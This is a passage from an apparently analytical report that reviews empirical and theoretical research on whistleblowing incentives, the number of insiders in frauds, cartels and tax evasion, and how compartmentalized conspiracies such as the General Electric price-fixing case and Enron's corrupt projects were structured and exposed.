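Governments can also forbid employers from firing whistleblowers. American employers may generally fire staff at will, but courts and legislatures in some states have made exceptions for workers who blow the whistle or claim compensation for an injury. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that injuries fell substantially in states that adopted such an exception. They attribute 14 percent of the decline in the rate of fatal injuries between 1979 and 1994 to the exception. It is unclear how much of this is due to whistleblowing, because the exception also made it safer to claim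 compensation, which gives employers a separate reason to prevent accidents.

### Raising the reward

The 2010 study had found that employees exposed a larger share of frauds in healthcare, where rewards are common, but healthcare differs from other industries in many ways. Dey and colleagues had a better comparison. The 94 federal district courts belong to 12 regional circuits, and a ruling by a circuit's appeals court binds only the courts below it. Three rulings made whistleblowing more lucrative in one circuit at a time:

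- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit decided that the Justice Department could influence a settlement only if it had joined the case, which gave whistleblowers more room to bargain.
- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit decided that damages could exceed the amount in the original complaint.
- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

The researchers compared courts in these circuits with courts elsewhere, before and after each ruling, using 5,138 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. The rulings increased the number of lawsuits by 6.9 percent. Because the average court received fewer than three such lawsuits a year, this is roughly one extra lawsuit per court every four or five years. The Justice Department investigated cases in the affected courts for 36.5 percent longer, and slightly more of them ended in a settlement. Both results suggest that the larger rewards did not mainly attract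 baseless claims. Employees were no less likely to report the problem inside the company first.

The main threat to this result is that whistleblowers can sue wherever the accused company does business, so some may have moved a lawsuit they would have filed anyway to a court where they could now expect more money. Dey and colleagues found no fall in lawsuits elsewhere, but a small shift spread over dozens of courts would be hard to detect. They also considered whether the Justice Department had become more active in the affected circuits. The effects were much smaller in cases the department brought on its own, which suggests that the whistleblowers had changed their behaviour.

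Rewards can also deter managers from cheating even if nobody claims them, as in the tax model. The SEC started its reward programme in 2011 because of the Dodd-Frank Act, but it covered all listed American companies at once, which left no obvious comparison group. The accounting scholars Berger and Lee found one in state law. Seventeen states and the District of Columbia already rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, including fraud by companies whose shares the state's pension fund owned. The SEC's programme therefore changed less for those companies than for the rest.

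Berger and Lee estimate that the programme reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent at newly exposed companies, compared with companies that state laws already covered. The probability had also fallen by 11.5 percent when the state laws took effect, and by more where the rewards were larger. Because the state laws took effect in different years, a single nationwide event cannot easily explain both results.

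The study's weak point is its measure of fraud. Berger and Lee used the F-score, which, as Chicago Booth explains, combines signs of trouble in a company's published accounts, such as the quality of its accruals (income and costs booked before any cash moves) and its need for outside finance. The F-score has the advantage of not depending on anyone getting caught, but a company can improve its score by accounting more cautiously, even if it had never committed fraud. Pension funds also choose which shares to buy, so the companies they invested in may have differed from the others in ways that mattered after 2011.

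### Showing that reports lead to action

Besides money and job security, employees may consider whether regulators will act. About half of the employees in the survey that Heese and Leonelli cite thought regulators were unwilling or unable to act against companies. Heese and Leonelli tested whether news of enforcement would change employees' behaviour.

OSHA's practice was to issue a press release about a safety violation when the penalty exceeded a threshold. Heese and Leonelli compared counties where a penalty had exceeded the threshold with counties where one had fallen short, within the same state and industry. Their data included over a million tips and 554 press releases from 2003 to 2023. After a press release, tips about nearby workplaces in that industry rose by about 15 percent. A typical press release led to 0.7 extra tips over six months, after which the effect disappeared. The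 extra tips appear to have been useful, because inspections rose by 14 percent and the violations inspectors found rose by 21 percent.

Publicity seems to have caused the increase in tips, which was significant only when news outlets covered the press release. A penalty above the threshold usually follows a worse violation, which local workers might have heard about without a press release, but tips had followed similar trends in both groups of counties beforehand, and a separate analysis built around the threshold gave consistent results. The effect was also concentrated in states with high union membership, perhaps because knowing that a regulator will act is of little use to employees who expect to lose their jobs for calling it.

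### Giving employees a stake in silence

Companies can also change employees' incentives to speak. A stock option lets an employee buy shares later at a price fixed today, so it is worth more if the share price rises. An employee with many options loses money when a fraud comes out and the share price falls. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined whether companies that falsify their results give more options to ordinary staff.

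According to Fortune (2017), the study covered 663 companies that faced lawsuits over their accounts between 1996 and 2011. These companies granted 14 percent more options during the alleged misreporting than companies that nobody had accused, and their grants dropped by 32 percent once it ended. Among the accused companies, those that no insider had reported granted 78 percent more options than those that whistleblowers exposed.

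This evidence is weaker than that from the other studies because the companies chose how many options to grant, and no outside event forced the change. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, called its evidence "largely circumstantial". *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management* describes two alternative explanations that Sloan proposed. A company short of cash may both overstate its results and pay staff in options because it cannot afford salaries. Or managers may inflate the share price and then take advantage of it by paying employees in overvalued options. Neither explanation requires a plan to buy silence, though in both cases the options could still discourage employees from speaking. The second explanation also fits the drop in grants after the misreporting ended.

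If options do keep people quiet, they weaken the idea that large groups leak, because everyone who holds them has the same reason for silence, as in the earlier example of firms where the whole staff keeps quiet. Telling another fifty option-holders about the fraud would then add less risk of detection than telling fifty people with nothing at stake.

### Changes in how many people know

Apart from the options study, these designs provide fairly good evidence that policy can change an insider's chance of speaking. Researchers did not count the insiders or change their number in any of these studies, so a model is needed to translate the results into an effect of numbers. In the independent-leak formula, when the overall risk is small, raising each insider's chance of speaking by 15 percent has about the same effect as having 15 percent more insiders. In the volunteer's dilemma, the two changes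 can have very different effects. With a hundred witnesses, reducing the harm a witness suffers by speaking from 50 to 40 percent of the benefit raises the chance of a report from about 50 to 60 percent, while doubling the number of witnesses leaves that chance almost unchanged.

The OSHA press releases may have come closest to changing the number of people who knew about wrongdoing. Tips about the kind of violation in the press release increased, but tips about unrelated violations did not. Some workers may have walked past an unguarded machine for years without realising it was illegal, and the news would have made them insiders. Others may have known all along and only then thought it worth reporting. The data do not show how many of the tips came from each group.

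Layoffs and automation reduce the number of insiders, but they would also change the reasons to speak, which would make the effect of having fewer insiders hard to isolate. A worker who loses her job takes her knowledge with her and no longer has that job to protect, but a non-disclosure agreement may still restrict her. According to GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, such agreements are common in many industries, even though various federal laws protect disclosures to federal authorities. Remaining colleagues may become more afraid of losing their own jobs. Consistent with this, according to Equitable Growth's summary of Dahl and Knepper's work, women in male-dominated workplaces became more reluctant to report harassment when unemployment was high.

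A count of detected cases also cannot show whether automation prevents wrongdoing or removes people who would notice it. If a company replaces half its bookkeepers with software and then has fewer known accounting violations, the software may have prevented errors and fraud, or fewer people may be left to notice them. To distinguish the two, a researcher would need an event like the Andersen episode that suddenly brought scrutiny to both companies that had automated and similar companies that had not. If automation had removed people who would have spoken up, the scrutiny should uncover more old frauds at the automated companies.

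## Data on the size of conspiracies and how long they last

The natural experiments changed insiders' reasons to speak, but nobody counted the insiders. Fraud examiners, prosecutors and competition authorities do count the people or firms involved in the cases they handle. As mentioned earlier, larger conspiracies don't come to light sooner in the ACFE's data, although they should if every extra person makes a secret harder to keep.

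### Frauds with one, two or more perpetrators

About half of the cases in the ACFE's 2026 survey involved collusion, meaning wrongdoing by two or more people acting together.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses | Median time to detection | Typical loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 to $250,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
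| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 to $580,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 to $1.6 million | 12 months | $27,000 |

The ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2014), which covers 1,483 cases, found no correlation between the number of perpetrators and how long a scheme lasted, consistent with the equal durations in 2026. Median losses in the 2014 edition rose from $80,000 for one perpetrator to $200,000 for two, $355,000 for three, $500,000 for four and $550,000 for five or more.

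Accomplices can make wrongdoing both harder and easier to detect. Many controls depend on separating duties, so that one employee orders goods, another approves the invoice and a third checks the bank statement. As the ACFE notes in its *Report to the Nations* (2018), people who conspire can get round such checks. A purchasing clerk who invents a supplier has little to fear if the manager who approves invoices takes a share. But the manager could then expose the fraud by confessing, boasting or quarrelling with the clerk over the money.

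The two effects could cancel out. For example, among 100 lone embezzlers, routine checks might expose 45 within a year, and people who know about the fraud might expose another 5. Among 100 groups of three, checks might expose only 35, but people who know might expose 15. Half of each set would be exposed within a year, so the median durations would be equal, even though people who know exposed three times as many groups as loners.

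In that example, talk accounts for 10 percent of first-year detections among loners and 30 percent among groups. Comparing how solo and group frauds were detected would therefore reveal more than comparing how long they lasted. The ACFE's regional figures weakly suggest that talk matters more in group frauds. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 58 percent of cases involved collusion (49 percent worldwide) and 54 percent were detected by tips (43 percent worldwide). Four of the other seven regions also exceeded both worldwide figures. But regions differ in many other ways, and a tip may come from a customer who doesn't know how many people took part.

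The ACFE also suggested in 2014 that bigger groups steal more because more people expect a payout, so larger losses don't necessarily mean that accomplices defeated the controls. That year's median loss per perpetrator was $80,000 for one person, $100,000 for two, about $118,000 for three and $125,000 for four. Between one perpetrator and four, the total median loss rose more than sixfold, while the amount per person rose by about half.

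#### Rank and type of scheme

Frauds by senior people more often involve collusion, and they last longer. In the 2018 *Report to the Nations*, about two thirds of frauds by owners and executives involved collusion, compared with 45 percent of other frauds. The median duration was 24 months for frauds by owners and executives, 18 for those by managers and 12 for those by other employees. Group frauds don't last longer than solo ones, even though they more often involve senior people, so they may be detected sooner than solo frauds by people of the same rank.

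The type of scheme partly offsets this. In 2014, 57 percent of group frauds involved corruption, such as kickbacks from suppliers, compared with 23 percent of solo frauds. People acting alone more often filed false expense claims or tampered with checks. In the 2026 data, corruption ran for a median of 12 months and false expense claims for 18, so solo frauds may have lasted as long as group frauds partly because they more often involved schemes that take longer to detect. False accounts, which take the longest to detect, were more common among groups. Separate medians for rank and scheme are not enough to estimate the effect of group size with both held fixed.

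#### How the survey selects its cases

The ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Groups take more money, so the survey over-represents them, and the share of all detected frauds that involve three or more perpetrators is probably below 31 percent.

The rule also distorts the durations. At the typical rates in the table, three or more people would steal $270,000 in ten months, while one person would need almost five years. A solo fraud is therefore unlikely to be an examiner's largest case unless it ran for a long time, and many short solo frauds never enter the data. Among all detected frauds, those by groups may well last longer than those by one person, which would mean that accomplices, on balance, delay detection.

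For the survey, examiners had to be reasonably sure that they had identified the perpetrators, but any accomplice they missed would make a group look smaller than it was. Other employees made up 48 percent of the accomplices, suppliers 29 percent and customers 11 percent, so the number of perpetrators can be larger than the number of insiders.

### Defendants in corporate fraud cases

Most of the ACFE's frauds had one or two perpetrators, but the corporate frauds that American prosecutors take to court tend to involve more. The sociologists Steffensmeier, Schwartz and Roche examined a Justice Department database for a 2013 study of women's role in corporate crime. According to Penn State's *Women still less likely commit corporate fraud*, it covered 83 frauds with 436 defendants between June 2002 and 2009, an average of 5.3 per fraud.

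A few very large cases could account for much of that average. If five of the frauds had 30 defendants each, the other 78 would average only 3.7. The average includes only participants whom prosecutors charged, so it leaves out witnesses and any participant against whom the evidence was too weak.

Selection probably raises the average number of defendants per case. Prosecutors often persuade minor participants to testify against their superiors in return for a lighter sentence. They can't do this with an executive who acted alone, so frauds with several participants are easier to bring to court. A high average may therefore mean that group frauds are easier to prove, rather than that most corporate frauds involve groups.

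Steffensmeier told Penn State that men who organise such schemes are less likely to recruit women as co-conspirators. This suggests that organisers don't choose accomplices at random from the staff. If they pick the people they trust most, the first few recruits should be less likely to leak than the average employee, and each later recruit should be more likely to leak than the one before.

For example, an organiser might have three close allies who each have a 0.5 percent chance of leaking in a year. The chance that at least one of them leaks is 1.5 percent. If the scheme then needs three more people, and the best available candidates each have a 2 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak rises to 7.3 percent. Doubling the number of accomplices raises the risk almost fivefold, whereas under the independent-leak formula with a single fixed rate, the risk would roughly double.

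This would also make the small conspiracies in court files a poor guide to what would have happened if the same organisers had needed more help. Witnesses are a separate risk, because organisers don't choose who happens to see the wrongdoing.

### Cartels with few and many members

Researchers usually measure a cartel's size by counting firms, each of which may contain several people who know. If larger cartels are both easier to discover and quicker to collapse, as Harrington and Wei suggest, their duration is hard to interpret. The table applies Harrington and Wei's formula to two invented cartels.

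| | 3 firms | 12 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of collapse | 5% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of discovery | 5% | 10% |
| Average duration | 10.3 years | 3.6 years |
| Share that the authorities ever discover | 51% | 36% |

The authorities are twice as likely to discover the larger cartel in any given year, but less likely to discover it over its whole life, because it usually falls apart before they notice it. Most of the difference in how long the two cartels last comes from members cheating on one another, so a researcher who found that large cartels are short-lived might wrongly conclude that having many members leads to quick exposure.

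The large cartels that exist may also be unusual. Twelve competitors are hard to organise, so they may form a cartel only if something holds them together, such as a trade association that collects everyone's sales figures. Even if those cartels last as long as cartels of three, adding nine members to an ordinary cartel could still shorten its life.

### Leniency programmes

Competition authorities use leniency programmes to give each cartel member a reason to report the others. The first member to confess and cooperate escapes punishment, while the rest face a full or partly reduced penalty. In the United States the first firm can avoid criminal prosecution, and in the European Union it can avoid the fine.

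A simple model shows how the number of members matters. The quantities are:

- V is what a firm expects to earn from the cartel if it continues.
- F is the penalty if another member confesses first.
- r is the chance that another member does so.

A silent firm can expect (1 − r)V − rF. A firm that confesses gives up the cartel's profits but pays no penalty, so it gets zero. Confessing is better when

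r > V/(V + F)

Without leniency, a firm has no reason to confess, because it would pay F for certain, which is the most it could pay if it stayed silent.

If each of the other n − 1 members has a chance a of confessing, for whatever reason, then r is 1 − (1 − a)^(n−1). If a is 5 percent, r is 10 percent in a cartel of three and 51 percent in a cartel of fifteen. If V and F are equal, a firm should confess once r passes one half, so the cartel is safe only if it has fourteen or fewer members.

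The limit is lower if more members share the same profits. Suppose V equals F in a cartel of three, and V shrinks as more firms join while F stays the same. Confessing then becomes worthwhile in a cartel of eight. If smaller firms also pay proportionally smaller fines, V and F shrink together and the limit returns to fifteen.

Fear can also reinforce itself. Once managers at one firm believe that confessing is in their interest, they should expect their rivals to believe the same. That belief raises a, which raises r for everybody, and the members may each try to reach the authorities first.

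Leniency reverses the logic of the volunteer's dilemma. A firm that stays silent while another confesses pays the penalty, so a firm that expects others to talk has a reason to talk first. Leniency also gives directors a strong reason to listen to an employee who reports that a sales division has been fixing prices, because a quick confession could spare the company.

Counts of confessions overstate how many stable cartels leniency breaks up. When a cartel is about to collapse, V is close to zero, so even a tiny risk that a rival will confess makes it worthwhile to confess first. The model therefore predicts many confessions from cartels that were ending anyway. These confessions still let the authorities punish the members and may deter other cartels from forming, but they do little to shorten the cartels they expose.

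A similar offer of leniency could turn the participants in a fraud at a single company against each other. At the battery company, the programmer who wrote the hidden code might confess before the head of engineering could blame him. The sales manager who heard about it over dinner has committed no crime, so the offer gives her no new reason to speak.

### Tax evasion in small and large firms

Kleven and colleagues use random tax audits of 1,650 Danish firms, so their sample isn't limited to frauds that had already been detected. The tax authority carried out the audits in 2007 on the previous year's taxes. Auditors found evasion equal to 4.7 percent of sales at firms with no employees, and the rate fell steeply as the number of employees rose.

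Random selection removes one large source of bias, because the auditors didn't choose firms that already looked suspicious. They could still miss evasion at the firms they visited. Kleven and colleagues think the true rate at firms without employees is much higher than 4.7 percent, since cash sales leave few traces. Auditors may also miss complicated tax shelters at large firms, which would make the real gap between small and large firms narrower than measured.

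Kleven and colleagues also cite Kumler, Verhoogen and Frías (2013), who found that payroll-tax enforcement in Mexico works better at larger firms. Kumler and colleagues compared the wages firms reported to the social security agency with the wages workers reported in a household survey, so their results didn't depend on what auditors could find. Workers have little reason to lie in a survey about wages their employer has hidden, although some may repeat the official figure out of caution.

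Both studies count all staff, and the tax model of Kleven and colleagues shows why this matters. In the version described earlier, everyone on the payroll knows about the evasion. In another version, employees know only whether the firm has hidden their own wages, so the firm can choose how many insiders to have. It does best by hiding the wages of its highest-paid employees and reporting everyone else's honestly.

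The table covers firms that pay all employees the same wage, assuming a leak rate of 1 percent per insider and a fine equal to the evaded tax. Hiding one more wage saves tax but raises the risk that a leak exposes all the wages already hidden, so the firm stops at 31 hidden wages.

| Employees | Employees whose wages the firm hides | Share of wages hidden | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 100% | 18% |
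| 50 | 31 | 62% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 31 | 3.1% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 31 | 0.3% | 27% |

The share of wages that the firm hides falls steeply with size, as in the Danish data, yet the three larger firms have the same number of insiders and the same chance of a leak. The evidence on firm size therefore supports the idea that firms cannot safely let thousands of employees know about a fraud, but it does not suggest that a fraud with 31 insiders is more likely to come out at a company with 10,000 employees than at one with 50.

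Large firms also differ from small ones in ways largely unrelated to the number of insiders. In the ACFE's 2026 data, 92 percent of organisations with at least 100 employees had an internal audit department, compared with 38 percent of smaller ones. The figures for external audits of the accounts were 91 and 51 percent. Auditors and formal records could produce much of the pattern in the tax data even if no employee ever talked.

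#### Reports per 100 employees

Comparing how often staff at small and large organisations report wrongdoing raises similar problems. In the ACFE's data, 85 percent of the larger organisations had a hotline, compared with 24 percent of the smaller ones. An employee of a small firm may tell the owner without anyone recording it.

The usual measure, reports per 100 employees, divides by all staff, most of whom may know of no wrongdoing. A firm of 50 people that records two reports a year has a rate of 4, while a firm of 5,000 that records 75 has a rate of 1.5. The lower rate could mean that employees of the large firm are less willing to speak, that there is less wrongdoing per employee, or that more people witness each incident. If ten people see the same false invoice and one reports it, the firm detects the fraud just as it would if all ten had, but it records only one report. The rate can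 therefore fall while the chance that each incident gets reported stays the same or even rises.

### Secrets with a list of the people who know

Planned mergers could provide a better test of whether secrets leak more when more people know them. Mergers are usually lawful, but news of one can move share prices, so companies try to keep them quiet until the announcement. European Union rules require listed companies to list everyone who has access to such inside information. This gives a count of the people who know, which is missing from the data on frauds, cartels and taxes.

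Completed mergers also become public whether or not anybody leaked them. A researcher could test whether deals with more people on the list were more often reported early by the press or preceded by a jump in the target's share price. Abandoned deals would still be missing from the data, and some companies may abandon a deal because it leaked, which would make leaks look rarer than they are.

Large deals need more bankers and lawyers, but they also attract more journalists and traders, so a fair comparison must match deals of similar value. A jump in the share price may reflect an outsider's good guess rather than a leak. People also leak mergers mainly to make money or to influence the deal, so even a clear effect of the number of insiders on leaks would apply only loosely to employees deciding whether to risk their jobs by reporting a fraud.

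## Theory and network studies of compartmentalization

Many people can work on a fraud without becoming insiders, as the battery company's second programmer did when she thought she was working on calibration. Suppose a scheme needs 40 people, and anyone who understands it has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a year. If all 40 understand it, the independent-leak formula gives a 33 percent chance of a leak that year. If only five do, and the other 35 know nothing of use to an investigator, the chance falls to 5 percent.

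This calculation assumes that dividing knowledge costs the organisers nothing, and that the 35 never notice anything odd. Both assumptions are doubtful.

### What secrecy costs

If the battery company's code misfires and slows charging in customers' homes, the second programmer will treat this as an ordinary bug and may well fix it by deleting the part that makes the fraud work. Her colleague can check every change she makes, which takes time, or tell her the truth, which creates another insider. If she asks why calibration software needs to know where the pack is, an evasive answer may make her suspicious.

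Secrecy also made instructions unclear at General Electric, which for years fixed prices with other American makers of heavy electrical equipment. When managers give illegal orders in code, their subordinates can't be sure what lawful orders mean either. Brooks, in *Business Adventures*, describes a company rule against discussing prices with competitors, which managers had to sign. Some of them thought the rule was only for show and believed that a boss who told them to obey it often wanted the opposite, especially if he winked. At a meeting in 1948, Robert Paxton, later the company's president, gave the usual warning about antitrust law. William Ginn, a sales executive, remarked that he hadn't seen him wink. Paxton replied that he meant it. Ginn still went on to fix prices, and later testified that he did so because two other superiors had told him to.

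Some writers see these costs as a weakness that outsiders can exploit. Katyal's *Conspiracy Theory* (2002) argues that governments can use what economists know about efficient firms to make conspiracies less efficient. Katyal says the law can damage trust between conspirators by, among other things, pushing them to monitor one another and to compartmentalize information. *The non linear effects of leaks on unjust systems of governance* (2006), an essay by the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, argues that fear of leaks makes the leaders of secretive organisations cut back on efficient internal communication. Neither work gives a figure for how much work a conspiracy loses by withholding information from its own members.

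### Cooperation against exposure

Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), in *How to Organize Crime*, modeled this trade-off formally. Members of a criminal group can't take each other to court, so they need some other way to make everyone do their share. A member can give a colleague information that could be used against him, such as his address or incriminating evidence, so that the colleague can punish him if he shirks. But if the authorities catch the colleague, they get that information too and catch both.

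In the model, each member repeatedly decides whether to contribute. A contribution adds λ to every member's payoff and subtracts c from the contributor's, where c is more than λ but less than λ times the number of members. With four members, λ = 1 and c = 2, each gets 2 if all contribute. A member who holds back while the other three contribute gets 3, so everyone has an incentive to hold back, but if they all do, they all get nothing. A large enough punishment for holding back removes this incentive.

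A member can suffer the punishment only once per period, so giving his information to a second colleague adds to his exposure without making him more reliable. In an efficient group, therefore, nobody needs to confide in more than one other person.

#### The four-person case

Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006) give a simple example in an earlier draft. Four people, A, B, C and D, can each reveal themselves to one of the others. The group gains 1 for each person who does so, because that person then cooperates, and loses 2 for each person the authorities catch. The authorities' chance of catching a person by their own efforts is 1/4 for A and for B, and β, which is at least 1/4, for C and for D.

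Confiding in someone does extra harm only if the authorities catch the confidant and would otherwise have missed the person who confided. If A and B confide in each other, the expected cost of each link is

2 × 1/4 × (1 − 1/4) = 3/8

This is less than the benefit of 1, so A and B should form a pair. C then has two options:

- He can pair up with D, at a cost of 2β(1 − β).
- He can confide in A. Catching either A or B now leads to C, because A and B lead to each other. The chance of catching at least one of them is 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16, so the link costs 2 × 7/16 × (1 − β).

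The two costs are equal when β is 7/16, or about 44 percent. Below that, D is a safer confidant than the pair A and B, and the group does best as two separate cells. Above it, D is riskier than the pair, and the group does best if C and D both confide in A or B.

| Chance of catching C or D directly (β) | Cost per link, C and D in their own cell | Cost per link, C and D confide in A or B | Better structure |
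|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.61 | Two cells |
| 44% | 0.49 | 0.49 | No difference |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.35 | Hierarchy |

The hierarchy limits exposure because information flows only upwards. A can expose C and D, but neither can expose A, so catching C leads the authorities no further.

The same pattern holds in larger groups. If the authorities are about equally likely to catch any member, the best structure is either separate pairs or no sharing of information. If the risks differ enough, the best structure is a hierarchy in which the most exposed members confide in one or two central members, whom the authorities are least likely to catch. Members with intermediate risks may form separate pairs outside the hierarchy.

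#### Bosses who take no part

In another version, the risk of getting caught depends on how active a person is. A full participant has a 1/4 chance of getting caught directly, and someone who does nothing has none. The group does best if A takes no part and the other three confide in him. Three people cooperate, the authorities never catch A, and the links subtract nothing from the group's payoff, so the net gain is 3. With two cells, all four cooperate, but each has a 7/16 chance of getting caught. That risk subtracts 3.5 in total, leaving a net gain of 0.5.

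The group's structure also depends on how the authorities divide their attention. Watching everyone equally can lead the group to form pairs. Baccara and Bar-Isaac find that the authorities would then do better to ignore one member and watch the rest equally, because the group would reorganise into a hierarchy around the unwatched member, and a hierarchy works less well for the group than pairs.

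A company can discipline its staff through promotion, pay and dismissal, so a manager may not need incriminating evidence to secure an employee's cooperation. That makes sharing knowledge less useful in a corporate fraud than in the model, and gives organisers more reason to tell people little. However, a real subordinate usually knows who gave him his orders. The model also has no whistleblowers, since its members reveal what they know only after the authorities have caught them.

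### When only some employees can reveal the fraud

The tax model of Kleven, Kreiner and Saez does include people who speak up unprompted. In the version described earlier, where employees know only about their own wages, the firm hides at most 31 wages, however many people it employs.

That figure assumes equal wages, a leak rate of 1 percent and a fine equal to the evaded tax. The expected gain from hiding n wages, measured in units of the tax on one wage, is then

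n × (2 × 0.99^n − 1)

The first factor is the tax the firm saves, and the second accounts for the chance that someone talks and the firm has to repay double that amount. The gain peaks at 14.4 when n is 31 and falls to zero when n reaches 69. The formula doesn't include the total number of employees, so the cap on n stays the same as the firm grows.

Kleven and colleagues think this version captures some of the tax evasion by large firms, which mostly comes from under-reporting profits through illegal tax shelters. A few key accountants understand the shelter, and the tax savings are large relative to the number of people who know about it.

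The result depends on Kleven and colleagues' assumption that one employee's proof leads investigators to the true books, and so to everyone else's hidden wages, even though she can prove only that the firm hid her own. If each leak exposed only the leaker's own wages, hiding a wage would save the firm the tax on it, with a 1 percent risk of costing twice that amount. The firm would then hide every wage, whether it had 50 employees or 50,000. Dividing knowledge among people therefore protects a fraud much less if the records still connect what each person knows.

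### What a partly informed insider can offer

An insider who wants to testify may know too little to convict anyone important. *Optimal Leniency and the Organization Design of Group Delinquency* (Immordino, Piccolo and Roberti, 2018) models two criminals who work either as equal partners or as boss and subordinate. Partners know a lot about each other, but a subordinate knows less about the boss. A legislator decides how much to reduce the sentence of someone who testifies.

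If subordinates know enough to convict their bosses, a generous amnesty is worthwhile, and it mainly breaks up hierarchies. If they know little, a smaller amnesty is better for the legislator and is still enough to turn partners against each other and eliminate partnerships. In both cases, a more generous amnesty makes people more willing to commit the crime because they expect a lighter sentence, so a boss can recruit subordinates more cheaply.

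Leniency for cartels, described earlier, is usually offered to firms. The economists Cécile Aubert and Patrick Rey and the law professor William Kovacic argued in 2006 that rewards for individual employees could deter cartels more effectively. As a hypothetical example, if an employee could collect $1 million for reporting a cartel, a firm might have to pay each informed employee that much to stay silent, which would cost $10 million for ten employees and $2 million for two. Rewards would make some cartels too expensive to run and give the rest a strong reason to let fewer employees know. A successful programme could therefore leave fewer insiders in each surviving cartel.

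### Price-fixing in the electrical equipment industry

The General Electric case is one of the few in which researchers have mapped who dealt with whom in a corporate conspiracy. According to Time's *The Great Conspiracy*, 29 companies and 44 of their executives came up for sentencing in 1961, and the government said the price-fixing had gone on for nearly 25 years. General Electric alone demoted, moved or cut the pay of 48 employees for their part in it. Prosecutors had indicted only 16 of them, a third of the participants the company identified.

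In a 1993 paper, the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner reconstructed the communication networks of three of the conspiracies, which involved switchgear, transformers and turbines. According to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*, they reasoned that a lawful business handles simple, routine work most efficiently through a hierarchy, and complex work by letting people at lower levels decide. If conspirators cared only about efficiency, the turbine network should have been the least centralized of the three, because turbines involved the most complex information.

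Baker and Faulkner found the reverse. The turbine conspiracy was the most centralized. The other two had a looser, two-tier structure, in which the lower tier largely ran itself and was buffered from the people above. They concluded that secret networks don't follow the same logic of efficiency as lawful ones.

A likely explanation is that routine sales can follow a rule that senior people need to approve only once. Larson (1968), in *Accounting and Reporting Problems of the Electrical Corporations and Utilities*, describes one such rule, the "phase of the moon" formula. Tables showed each company when it was its turn to bid low, and kept the bids far enough apart to look competitive. The conspirators still had to meet often to check how well the scheme was working and to settle disputes. Each turbine order left more to decide, which would have drawn senior people into the discussions.

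Secrecy made even the meetings unreliable. Reason's *The Great Electrical Equipment Conspiracy* reproduces Senate testimony in which one participant said that nobody had put anything in writing, and that he might have left a meeting believing the others had understood the price level while they believed the same of him. Another said that agreements lasted only until someone reached a telephone. The witnesses had good reason to portray the price-fixing as a failure, because customers were suing for triple damages, but the lack of written terms must have made cheating harder to prove.

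#### Who got convicted

Baker and Faulkner also tested which positions in the network made a guilty verdict more likely. In descending order of importance, these were:

1. being in the thick of the conspiracy
2. taking part in one of the decentralized conspiracies
3. being a top executive in the centralized turbine conspiracy
4. being a middle manager

The importance of dealing with many conspirators fits Baccara and Bar-Isaac's model, since each of them is a potential witness. In the model, the boss has the safest position, but only if he takes no part. Turbine executives who had to discuss complicated orders themselves gave up that protection, so the result for them only appears to conflict with the model.

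These results concern who was convicted after the conspiracies were exposed and don't measure how likely each conspiracy was to be exposed. Deals with prosecutors may also have affected the verdicts. Some executives testified in return for immunity, so a person at the centre of a network could have escaped conviction because he knew enough to bargain with.

#### How the conspiracy came out

Larson traces this investigation to complaints from two groups of outsiders. Smaller manufacturers accused the large companies of selling below cost during price wars, and electricity companies complained that they kept receiving identical bids. The Justice Department ordered an FBI investigation, which was under way by 1958. In May 1959 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power producer, published a set of sealed bids in its weekly newspaper, and a local reporter noticed that they were the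 same, some to the fourth decimal place.

Employees later gave crucial evidence. In October 1959 a court jailed four Ohio businessmen in a separate antitrust case. Time reports that this frightened the electrical executives under investigation, and that some agreed to testify against colleagues in return for immunity. I-T-E Circuit Breaker, a much smaller company than General Electric, also cooperated with the grand jury and told its employees to do the same. The first indictments, in February 1960, named the company but none of its staff.

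The conspirators could limit what their own colleagues knew, but they had to show their prices to every customer. In that respect, concealment was harder for them than for the battery company, whose customers see a pack that has passed its test.

### Emails at Enron

Investigators of later frauds have been able to use company emails. Aven (2015), in *The Paradox of Corrupt Networks*, compared corrupt and legitimate projects at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. There were three of each, according to The Daily Star, and the corrupt ones were called JEDI, Chewco and Talon. Aven's earlier dissertation, *The network structures of corrupt innovations*, used emails from 1998 to 2002.

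Members of the corrupt projects exchanged fewer emails, and fewer of their relationships were reciprocal. Science News (2011) describes their network as a sparse hub and spokes rather than a dense web. A small, relatively well-informed group at the centre wrote to people who had little contact with one another. Baccara and Bar-Isaac's hierarchy has much the same structure.

The longer people had worked on a corrupt project, the more their emails resembled those of people on legitimate projects. This may be because they came to trust each other, or because the work suffered until they began to communicate normally. Either way, if the emails carried information about the fraud, a scheme that began with a few insiders may have gained more over time, in which case a count from its first month would be misleading.

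The six projects had 397 members on average, according to Aven's (2018) *Erratum*, which corrects a lower figure in the original article. Their size is another reason to distinguish participating in a project from knowing its purpose, since nothing suggests that hundreds of people understood each corrupt deal. Emails also miss whatever people said in person or by phone. Someone hiding a fraud might write less and talk more, which would make the network look sparser than it was.

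Three corrupt projects at one company are a small sample, and other research adds little. In *Covert networks*, a review covering groups from terrorists to suffragettes, Oliver (2014) found few studies that compare secret networks with open ones, and no consensus on what secret networks look like. Oliver also warns against assuming that members designed the structure, because they may never see the whole network. A sparse pattern at Enron could have arisen because a careful organiser planned it, or because many people separately decided to put less in writing.

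### People who see one odd detail

Compartmentalization could also make detection more likely. A person who knows the whole scheme has often taken part in it and has something to lose if it comes out. Someone who sees only an odd detail may have no loyalty to the scheme, and may mention the detail to an outsider without realising that it could expose the wrongdoing.

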